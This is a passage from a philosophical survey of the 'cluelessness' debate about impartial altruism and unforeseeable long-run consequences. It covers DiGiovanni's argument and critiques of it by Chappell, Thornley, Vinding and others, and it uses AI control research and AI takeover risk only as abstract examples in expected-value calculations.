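| Research lowers the risk of Rogue | −0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| Research raises the risk of Rogue | 0.005 × 0 | 0.010 × 0.6 | 0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| Averted takeovers all lead to Benevolent | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.002 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.0010 |
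| Most averted takeovers lead to Other | −0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0004 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0.0016 × −0.2 | −0.0003 |

The first pair concerns what DiGiovanni calls outcome robustness. An intervention has this property if moving its target in the intended direction would make the world better. Preventing an AI takeover doesn't have it if space colonization by humans might be worse than colonization by AI. He thinks it is unclear which would be worse, since humans might reflect less than AIs before fixing their values in place, or be less cooperative.

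The other pairs concern implementation robustness. An intervention is robust in this sense if it moves its target the intended way without side effects large enough to outweigh the benefit. Control research could make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk of a takeover, as in the second pair. Or it could prevent takeovers but intensify an AI race that ends in a war with new weapons, which is one way of reaching the Other future in the third pair. DiGiovanni credits the distinction to Anni Leskelä, and thinks people often call an intervention robust after checking only one of the two.

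The first pair doesn't isolate outcome robustness as neatly as he suggests, because someone could be sure that kind humans would do better than rogue AI and still get a negative total. With the other numbers fixed, the total becomes negative once the Benevolent future is worth less than 1.42, which is still twice the value of Rogue. This happens because only half of the averted takeovers lead to the Benevolent future, and nearly all the rest lead to Other, which has a value of zero here.

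DiGiovanni says he "pulled" the figures "out of thin air", and that this is the point, since he sees no reason to settle on narrower ranges. If the ranges are anything like his, whether the total effect is positive or negative depends on which values one picks from them. The example also shows which inputs matter most, but since the figures are invented, it can't be evidence that control research might do harm overall. A critic has to defend a narrower range for particular inputs, such as the value of a future run by rogue AI.

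She could also object to how he combines them. For simplicity, DiGiovanni lets the value of each future vary independently of the others, so a fairly good Rogue future can go with a poor Benevolent one. But the same facts may affect both. If minds in space tend to flourish whoever is in charge, both futures should be valuable, and the combination of 0.7 and 0.2 may not belong in the set. Greaves and MacAskill deny that any reasonable distribution makes work on AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they greatly underestimate how such work could backfire. His table gives examples of backfiring but doesn't show that a reasonable person must take them seriously. He relies on the arguments about biased samples and coarse categories to show that.

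### Six ways out

Other writers have proposed ways of choosing that might avoid these problems, though not all of them had unawareness in mind. DiGiovanni considers six.

The simplest objection appeals to symmetry. If we have no idea what is in the catch-all, we have no reason to think it favors one action over another, so we might treat its effects as equal and decide based on what we know. DiGiovanni answers that we do have some information about it. When the campaigner discovers that sympathy for AI systems could help those systems take over, one pessimistic hypothesis leaves the catch-all, which might make the rest look slightly better. But the discovery also suggests that there may be more hypotheses like it, which makes the rest look worse. It would be a coincidence if these two considerations balanced exactly, so even if the effects were symmetric before, she can't assume that they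 are now.

Robi Rahman replied in a comment on DiGiovanni's restatement that this is good news, since she can update in whichever direction the new information points. DiGiovanni said it points in several directions, with no clear way to weigh them. The symmetry view could still hold if "no clear way to weigh them" meant "equal in expectation", but he has already rejected that inference for the pause.

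Robert Jones, posting on behalf of the AI model Claude in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's session, raised an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn holds coins with a grey side and a black side, and for every coin with bias x it holds one with bias 1 − x. If you draw a coin and toss it, your credence in grey should be one half, even though you know nothing about that coin's bias. Jones asked why we shouldn't treat the catch-all the same way. DiGiovanni agrees about the urn, but argues that we can have general reasons to think a set of hypotheses is lopsided, such as the ways our attention is biased, without knowing any of its members. Jones then asked whether those reasons justify only limited imprecision about the catch-all. If so, that imprecision may not outweigh a strong case based on what we do know.

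Extrapolation treats the considerations we know of as a sample of all of them. We may be biased, but if we don't know in which direction, we could assume the bias is zero on average. DiGiovanni rejects this for the same reason he rejects symmetry.

Past success seems a more promising guide, but DiGiovanni considers it only weak evidence. Brian Tomasik, an effective altruist writer, imagines an altruist in 1800 who promotes peace, reflection and wisdom. She would have done well without foreseeing the next two centuries, so perhaps the same policies will do well now. But human welfare over those centuries depended mostly on economics, politics and human biology, which are more familiar than the forces that might govern a civilization spread across space. The record also looks worse once we count farmed animals, since industrial societies built factory farms. Weak evidence doesn't determine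 which of two incomparable options is better, just as the extra signatures didn't settle the question of the pause.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has defended simple arguments by saying that long ones have more places to go wrong. DiGiovanni accepts that each complicated effect is less likely than a simple one, but argues that complicated effects may still matter in total because there may be many of them. Even an argument with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to be right, has about a 35 percent chance of being right throughout. To ignore such effects, we would need a reason to think that they are unlikely even taken together, or that they roughly average out.

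DiGiovanni considers a focus on near-term lock-in one of the strongest approaches. Some events in the next few decades, such as human extinction or an AI takeover, could permanently set the course of the future. They are close enough to influence, so an altruist could focus on them and ignore most of what happens between them and the far future. The control example already follows this approach, and DiGiovanni thinks it fails on both kinds of robustness.

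He adds a case where the intervention looks much better. Suppose we know that Benevolent is better than Rogue and Rogue is better than Malevolent. Benevolent is worth 70 to 75, Rogue 40 to 65, and Malevolent 0 to 30. An intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from Rogue to Benevolent and only 1 point from Rogue to Malevolent. In the worst case its effect is

0.10 × (70 − 65) + 0.01 × (0 − 65) = −0.15,

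so it isn't better than doing nothing under every distribution, even though it is ten times as likely to help as to harm. In the best case, however, the effect is

0.10 × (75 − 40) + 0.01 × (30 − 40) = +3.4.

Almost the whole range is positive, and the options are incomparable only because a small part of it is not. Anyone who doubts that one extreme combination should prevent a comparison will see this case as an objection to maximality, so DiGiovanni's reply to the lock-in approach is only as strong as his case for maximality.

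Capacity-building means leaving the hard decisions to successors who share our values and know more. One way to do this is to gain influence by building movements or shaping AI policy. DiGiovanni thinks this faces the same difficulties as lock-in. For instance, helping the United States win an AI race might spread liberal values but also make misaligned AI more likely. Another way is to save money and do research without publicizing much of it. He says even this has side effects. People might copy the saver and miss a chance to fund something urgent, and research on one question changes which options the researcher later notices.

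These side effects look small next to a war or a takeover, but DiGiovanni has a better reply that doesn't depend on them. Suppose that if you thought more, you would later choose action A, which is certainly better than doing nothing. If you didn't, you would choose action B, which is incomparable with doing nothing. A may still be incomparable with B, in which case you have no impartial reason to think more.

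### Dickens on induction

In his entry to the essay competition, Michael Dickens argues that DiGiovanni's case proves too much, because it would also apply to ordinary choices such as eating a sandwich. What we are unaware of lies outside our models, so we can't use even a good model of digestion to work out how much it leaves out. We have to rely on induction, but nobody has eaten this particular sandwich before, and next year's geopolitics will be new too. If past experience is still a guide in those cases, Dickens sees no point at which it stops being one, though it becomes weaker.

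DiGiovanni answers, as he does about presents and headaches, that the difference is one of degree. He also argues that we have specific reasons to expect weighty unknown considerations on both sides, and he denies that their mere possibility is enough to make two options incomparable. He admits that nobody can measure how imprecise our understanding is, but he thinks it is hardly arbitrary to judge informally that we understand sandwiches better than the far future. That judgment is hard to disagree with, but it establishes only that we understand the far future less well. Dickens can accept this and conclude that his estimates should be more uncertain.

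Dickens also points out that mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so people can have good reasons that they can't state. DiGiovanni doesn't ask for a formal justification, only for more reason to favor one verdict than the other. The comparison with mathematics is also weak because later proofs show whether mathematicians' hunches were right, while nobody can check a hunch about the total consequences of an action.

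Dickens hopes that theorists will eventually show how to predict under unawareness. He imagines a large grid running Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on and off. An observer sees only a small square and has to guess whether the whole grid will contain more of a good pattern or a bad one. Dickens expects the observer to beat chance if the cells outside the square are random. That seems plausible, but random cells have no systematic tendency to favor either pattern, so assuming randomness means assuming the symmetry that DiGiovanni disputes.

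### Choices that seem to escape

Another competition entry, written as a short story, disputes the claim that the premise holds for every pair of actions. Passengers ride a train toward a country where preferences about the impartial good are arbitrary, and at each station they face a choice slightly less clear than the last. The first is whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. Next they can stop a hostile superintelligence, and then a group of hostile bioengineers, from trying to do the same. Much later they can try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

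Uncertainty grows along the way. If an attack fails, the survivors may become more careful and so less likely to go extinct later. This matters little for the superintelligence, which would probably succeed, but more for a nuclear attack that many people might survive. Persuading a government to worry about nuclear war could also make it quicker to retaliate. The passenger who speaks for DiGiovanni's view gets off well before the first realistic choice, but she can't say exactly where the border is.

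The story assumes that extinction is bad, which some passengers doubt, but it still shows that caring about the impartial good doesn't by itself make every choice indeterminate. DiGiovanni can accept this, because his claim is about the choices people actually face. He said, when asked about this under his restatement, that we are "currently, probably" clueless about any two actions. The story's narrator finds no realistic exception either. But a single exception would refute a claim about all available actions, and DiGiovanni has worked through only a few cases in detail.

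### Learning by acting

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, July 2026) uses simulated agents to examine whether imprecision has to prevent people from learning. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results.

In the first simulation, agents choose at each of 500 steps between ten interventions of unknown value and a safe option worth zero. Acting gives them noisy feedback. A Bayesian with precise probabilities averaged about 661 units over 300 runs. An agent with imprecise credences that picked at random among the permissible options averaged about 670, statistically the same. A third agent had the same credences but took the safe option unless an intervention was better even in the worst case. It never acted, so it learned nothing about the interventions and gained no units.

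The second simulation has one choice, symmetric evidence and no feedback. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than flipping a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about choices like this, but argues that altruists choose policies over time and learn as they go.

The third model compares staying in a familiar field, worth 1 unit per step, with trying an unfamiliar one. With probability p the new field is worth 2 per step. Otherwise the agent loses 50 units, and also the unit she would have earned at home, before going back. Over T steps, exploring gains T if things go well and loses 51 if they don't, so it is better when

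p > 51/(T + 51).

The threshold is 0.34 for 100 steps and 0.09 for 500 steps. If p could be anything from 0.15 to 0.9, exploring for 500 steps is better under every distribution, so the agent can compare the two policies without a precise probability.

DiGiovanni made three objections to the model. First, the agent that always plays safe isn't following his advice, since he doesn't recommend inaction. Second, the simulated agent learns everything from a single visit, whereas in reality it is much easier to discover some new considerations than to discover all those that could reverse the verdict. Third, nobody knows T. The third objection seriously weakens the model, because at p = 0.15 exploring is better only if T is more than 289. If T could be anything from 100 to 500, the two policies are incomparable again.

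dan.pandori accepted the point about inaction but still expects acting to teach us enough to rule out some options, and regards the rest as a disagreement about facts. The models can't settle that disagreement, because they assume an answer to how much an agent learns by acting. They do show that incomparability needn't stop anyone from learning where feedback exists.

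## How to choose when total consequences cannot be compared

There might be a good impartial reason to prefer one action over another even if nobody can tell which has the better total consequences. DiGiovanni's normative premise rules this out because it makes an idealized self the standard for such preferences.

### Chappell and the badness of nuclear war

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks some actions are plainly worse than others, so DiGiovanni's argument must go wrong somewhere. His example in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) is that starting a nuclear war would be worse in prospect than not starting one. He is more confident of this than he is that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

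Chappell doubts the conceptual premise because a precise credence could be the right one even if we don't know how to arrive at it. He doubts the normative premise because of Caspar Hare's cases, such as one in which you prefer one of two boxes but would lose that preference if you looked inside. He also borrows Hare's view that a consideration is a reason to do X rather than Y only if it counts in favor of X and not of Y. Our ignorance of the far future doesn't favor either option, so he concludes that we still have our reason to save a life.

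The box example doesn't help much with the case of nuclear war. Maximality already favored the box with the bonus, whereas DiGiovanni thinks reasonable probability distributions lead to different conclusions about the war. He also thinks we have specific reasons on both sides, not just ignorance. Chappell grants that the expected value is a judgment call when people see many considerations and can't tell how to weigh them.

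A critic on the forum asked why anyone should trust Richard Chappell's judgment. The critic imagined an "Anti-Richard" who has the same evidence but thinks a nuclear war would be good overall, because the survivors might be more careful or aliens with better values might replace us. Chappell replied that no procedure can settle such disputes, and that a skeptic could ask the same about induction. The critic answered that we have reason to trust people who say that jumping off a cliff is deadly, since evolution selected against those who thought otherwise. Nothing similar has trained our judgments about the whole future. This weakens Chappell's appeal to intuition, but evolution didn't train our judgments about maximality or the normative premise either.

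Chappell also proposes that an action's visible value tends to predict its invisible value. If so, saving lives is probably good in the long run and nuclear war is probably bad. The critic points out that humans visibly do enormous harm to farmed animals, so the same principle could count in favor of human extinction. To avoid that result, Chappell has to weigh the principle against other considerations, and DiGiovanni doubts that anyone knows how to do that.

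### The essay competition

Chappell wrote too late to enter the Effective Altruism Forum's competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The organizers, Tremlett and Aldred, offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique strong enough to change the debate (*Announcing*, 2026). They received 76 essays and published a selection during the week of 17 August 2026.

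The judges were Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. One forum user complained that DiGiovanni, whose work was being criticized, and his co-author Clifton made up most of the panel. The organizers agreed that this wasn't ideal, but said they had tried to recruit other experts and that Mogensen had no part in DiGiovanni's posts. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) announced in *Results* on 29 August that the judges had withheld the large prize. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays, but hadn't significantly changed their minds. Since all three had already defended cluelessness in their own work, their decision is only weak evidence that the critiques fail.

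### Starting from reasons

Several entrants criticized the normative premise. Some argued that it rests on confusing ideal justification with the kind people can actually have, since our evidence and values can support a preference even if we have no idea what an idealized self would think. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) also lists essays by the philosophers Nicholaos Jones, on making impartial comparisons "without modal completeness", and Marc Moffett, on agency and altruistic preference. The judges shortlisted Moffett's essay as particularly well argued but considered it less relevant to action.

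Aitchison (2026), in *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, objects that the premise requires people to compare whole futures before they can act on reasons they understand. His example is a £1,000 donation to prevent malaria. The cost to the donor is a modest reason against giving, and the chance of saving a child is a strong reason in favor. A child who is saved may eat animals for decades, which could be a very strong reason against giving, but nobody knows how strong. Aitchison would begin with these reasons and reach an overall verdict only if they can be weighed against each other.

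He also finds the idealized self unclear, because it might have only our evidence or might know everything. Even an all-knowing judge might have no common scale for human happiness and the pain of fish. DiGiovanni replied in September 2026 that the idealized self's values can be imprecise, and that strictly speaking his argument doesn't depend on deferring to it. DiGiovanni doesn't insist on expected value, but in his question session with Tremlett he said that someone who can't specify another method of combining the consequences will struggle to show that such a method favors her action.

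DiGiovanni's main reply is that identifying a reason to donate isn't enough, because the balance of reasons has to favor donating. Aitchison accepts that in the malaria case we may still be clueless about that balance. Aitchison's approach describes the donor's situation clearly but doesn't settle whether she should donate.

### Thornley on mixed actions

Elliott Thornley argues that some impartial preferences are justified once we consider actions that involve chance. For example, suppose your representor contains two probability distributions and every average of them. Action A has an expected value of 10 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, B has 0 and 10, and C has 4 under both. Neither A nor B beats C under both distributions, so maximality permits C. But you could toss a fair coin and do A on heads and B on tails. This has an expected value of 5 under every distribution,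 so on Thornley's argument you should prefer it to C.

Thornley calls an action nowhere-optimal if it isn't the best available under any distribution in the representor. With a finite number of actions, some mixture of actions always beats a nowhere-optimal one, as long as the representor is closed and contains all the averages of its members. Without the averages, this can fail. If C were worth 6 and the representor contained only the two original distributions, C would be best under neither, but no mixture of A and B would be worth more than 6 under both.

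Thornley also thinks choosing C can be wrong even when no coin is involved. If A saves 100 lives when some claim is true, B saves 100 when it is false, and C saves one either way, choosing C seems wrong even if you have no idea whether the claim is true. He concludes that you must be justified in preferring A or B to C, although you can't expect your idealized self to agree.

Thornley's real-world example is giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish. He argues that no amount of reflection could convince you that $5 does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01. But one commenter pointed out that $5 might tie with those amounts for the best, in which case it isn't nowhere-optimal. Another, Jim Buhler, asked whether the same test would rule out any donation to any charity. Thornley replied that extreme options, such as giving away all your money, can pass it.

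Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one probability distribution. To find one, you can use the probabilities you would name if forced to. This is close to ordinary expected value reasoning, but it gives the chosen action much weaker support. In Clifton's example, working at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best under one distribution and terrible under another that favors leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's rule would permit both actions, and it would permit work against extreme future suffering for the same reason. Clifton doesn't think such weak support should override other moral views.

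Clifton also dislikes having to prefer the coin toss to C, because you know you will lose that preference once the coin lands. Thornley answers that avoiding this has drawbacks. For instance, you would have to deny that you can expect your idealized self to favor an action with a higher expected value under every distribution. His argument seems to refute the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified, at least for anyone who accepts maximality. But it mostly rules out options like C and leaves the choice between AI safety and malaria nets open.

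### Vinding on preference by degree

Magnus Vinding (2026) objects to maximality itself in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. He imagines a group of beings who face torture for life. You can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing because one end of the range is slightly negative. If a tiny piece of evidence ruled out the added nanosecond, maximality would suddenly require you to act.

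He would let preferences come in degrees. If one action is better under every distribution, the preference for it is complete. Otherwise, one simple measure is

degree of preference for A over B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B),

where the midpoints and half-widths are those of each action's range of expected values. The pause in AI development, whose value ran from −10 to 30, has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 20, so it gets a degree of 0.5 over doing nothing. The lock-in example that ran from −0.15 to +3.4 gets about 0.92.

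But the result depends on where the ranges end. DiGiovanni's three pairs of totals for AI control research, treated as ranges, give degrees of about −0.36, −0.8 and a little over 0.5. DiGiovanni objects to Vinding's approach that once we account for unawareness, we can't say whether the upper end of a range is further from zero than the lower end. Vinding replies that vague endpoints leave fewer comparisons indeterminate under his approach than under maximality. That may be true, but he still needs to argue that his approach settles the comparisons altruists care about.

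Another judge objected that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the verdict. Vinding himself gave an example in which, under four distributions, A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, while B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. A's range has the higher midpoint, so A is better to degree 0.5. Adding background consequences worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options changes A's range to −2 to 0 and B's to −1 to 1, so B is now better to degree 0.5. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the background affects what we expect of the total outcome. But it is awkward for an impartial altruist, since events in a distant galaxy that she can't influence could change which charity she should support.

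Vinding's approach still gives some support to near-term work. If a donation is certain to do d units of direct good and its other effects range from −h to h, its degree over doing nothing is d/h, as long as d is smaller than h. If the donation saves one life and its other effects could add or subtract up to 1,000 lives, the degree is only 0.001. He puts more weight on research to improve our estimates and on capacity-building, which means building up money and people for later use. He also suggests making future AI systems cooperative and strengthening norms for peaceful bargaining. DiGiovanni repeats his objection that the side effects of capacity-building may dominate. Vinding answers that large, uncertain side effects should weaken the case for a strategy without eliminating it.

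### Bracketing the unclear effects

Bracketing means basing a choice only on the consequences you aren't clueless about. In *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* (2025), Clifton looked for a way to act on some reasons when there is no principled way to weigh others, such as those about the long-run future. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, turned the idea into two formal theories in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025).

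Clifton (2025) returns to Mogensen's choice between malaria nets and Make-A-Wish in an accompanying post, *Bracketing cluelessness*. You can compare the charities' effects on the children who would get malaria and on the sick child whose wish would come true, but once you include everyone else, you are clueless about which charity does more good. Clifton suggests that cluelessness about everyone else doesn't cancel the reason to favor the nets based on their effects on these children, so you should pay for the nets.

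The two theories differ in when they add up welfare across people. In bottom-up bracketing, you determine which option is better for each person, set aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, you identify the groups whose total welfare you can compare between the options, but that you can't enlarge without losing the ability to compare. The theory favors an option if every such group does better under it.

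They can disagree. Suppose you have no idea how likely some event is, and your choice affects three people as follows.

| Option | Event | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A | doesn't happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B | happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | doesn't happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A is certainly better for Person 1. For Person 2, A is better only if the event has a probability above 2/3, and for Person 3 only if it is below 1/3, so both comparisons are unclear. Bottom-up bracketing therefore favors A. Top-down bracketing favors B, because the three people together get 20 under B and 11 under A, whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version because it can favor an option whose total is lower in every case.

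*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second place, defends it. The essay argues that if altruistic reasons come from individual people, Person 1 has a complaint against B and nobody has a clear complaint against A. One judge wasn't convinced, because if we use the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 under B, A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. The verdict therefore depends on how we identify people.

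Top-down bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Suppose that for one person, A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, but for a second person, it is unclear how A compares with B or how B compares with C. If C is worse than A by 2 for the first person but better by at least 8 for the second, the theory favors A over B, B over C, and C over A. Clifton accepts this and suggests ruling out an option only if another option beats it and everything it beats.

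### Rival ways of grouping the effects

A more serious problem for bracketing is that its verdict can depend on how people group the same effects. In Aitchison's malaria example, bracketing seems to favor the donation if we set aside its unclear effects on animals. A commenter instead put the animals that the saved children will eat in one group, and the children and all other animals in another. Bracketing then counts against the donation, because it is bad for the first group and its effect on the second is unclear.

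*Impartial Partially* answers that the individual is the natural unit, and that we should consider everything that might happen to each individual before we set anyone aside. This prevents people from choosing whatever grouping suits them. But even a shopping trip can change which people exist. Clifton imagines Alice, who will exist and have a happy life only if you choose option A. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero for her, her welfare counts in favor of A. Huge numbers of possible future people would count in favor of each option in this way, and we would be clueless about the balance. DiGiovanni seconded this objection.

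Impartial Partially replied that when many people have real complaints on both sides, a good theory shouldn't give a verdict. DiGiovanni agreed that the lack of a verdict is no reason to reject the theory, but it does undermine the essay's claim to offer practical guidance.

Using places and times instead of people might avoid the problem. We may be clueless about whether a given region of the far future would be happier under A or B, and could then set that region aside. But a region of space and time doesn't seem to matter morally, as Clifton himself says. So the version of bracketing with the best moral motivation seems to give little guidance, and the version that supports malaria nets is less well motivated.

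If bracketing works, it tends to favor near-term causes, although effects on farmed and wild animals can still complicate the case for them. Work against extreme suffering in the distant future would lose most of its support, because we would set aside its effects there. Preventing an AI takeover could still matter for people alive today, but someone would have to show that a particular project reduces that risk and does more for the beneficiaries we still count than the best work on animal welfare.

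### Bracketing moral views

tobycrisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, describes a natural response to these difficulties. If the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over another, so we might as well assume that it is wrong. DiGiovanni would rather fall back on honesty and compassion, but he has to explain how these can guide someone who also cares about total consequences.

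In October 2025, DiGiovanni proposed bracketing normative views instead of effects. A normative view, as he uses the term, combines a moral theory with principles for forming beliefs and making decisions. In his example, kicking a puppy might outrage a bystander who works in AI safety and make her work harder, with unclear consequences for the far future. Someone who cares only about total consequences therefore can't say that kicking the puppy is worse than leaving it alone.

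Averaging that view with others can still leave you without guidance. Suppose you give 90 percent weight to a view on which kicking the puppy is worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000, and 10 percent to your conscience, on which it is worth −1. The average ranges from −900.1 to 899.9, so kicking the puppy could still be better or worse than not kicking it. Metanormative bracketing looks for the largest sets of views that, taken together, determine what you should do. Here the only such set is your conscience alone, so on this approach you shouldn't kick the puppy.

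Under this rule, you can still weigh the remaining views by how much is at stake, rather than simply counting them as votes. If you think shrimp probably matter very little but might matter a lot, the possible harm to them can outweigh the small pleasure of eating them.

But people can group moral views in different ways too. Suppose you give some weight to a near-term view that favors an intervention, and some to several long-term views that disagree about it. If you combine the long-term views into one, that view gives no verdict, so you set it aside and favor the intervention on the near-term view. Someone else with the same beliefs might keep one long-term view that opposes the intervention separate and combine all the others, including the near-term one, into a view that gives no verdict. She would then reject the intervention.

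DiGiovanni admits that there is no obvious way to divide up moral views and leaves the extent of the problem to later work. He argues that under any reasonable division we will still rule out obviously immoral acts, because much more of our moral thinking counts against them than for them. That is plausible for acts like kicking puppies, but altruists rarely agree that strongly about which cause to support.

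### DiGiovanni's own priorities

DiGiovanni thinks his approach probably favors near-term causes, though he isn't confident of this. He rejects the objection that long-term views should win because they involve far more welfare. Their huge figures come from precise beliefs or intuitions that he considers weak grounds for action, so he thinks we can't put them on the same scale as the smaller figures of near-term views. He finds the case for bracketing, or setting aside unclear consequences, stronger, but doesn't give it much weight in absolute terms because it has unsolved problems.

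Long-term views could still guide some decisions. DiGiovanni contrasts choosing a career, where long-term work may mean giving up a lot of near-term good, with advising a friend who works on an AI company's safety team. Giving the advice sacrifices little near-term good and matters a great deal by long-term standards, so he thinks you should give whatever advice seems best on your long-term views.

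His approach could also give someone mostly concerned with suffering an unexpected reason to support eating fewer animal products, if she gives some weight to classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally. This change in diet spares farmed animals, but it may leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. For someone who cares mainly about suffering, bracketing may therefore support both sides. A classical utilitarian may be clueless about whether wild animals' lives are good or bad and so set them aside, in which case bracketing favors the change.
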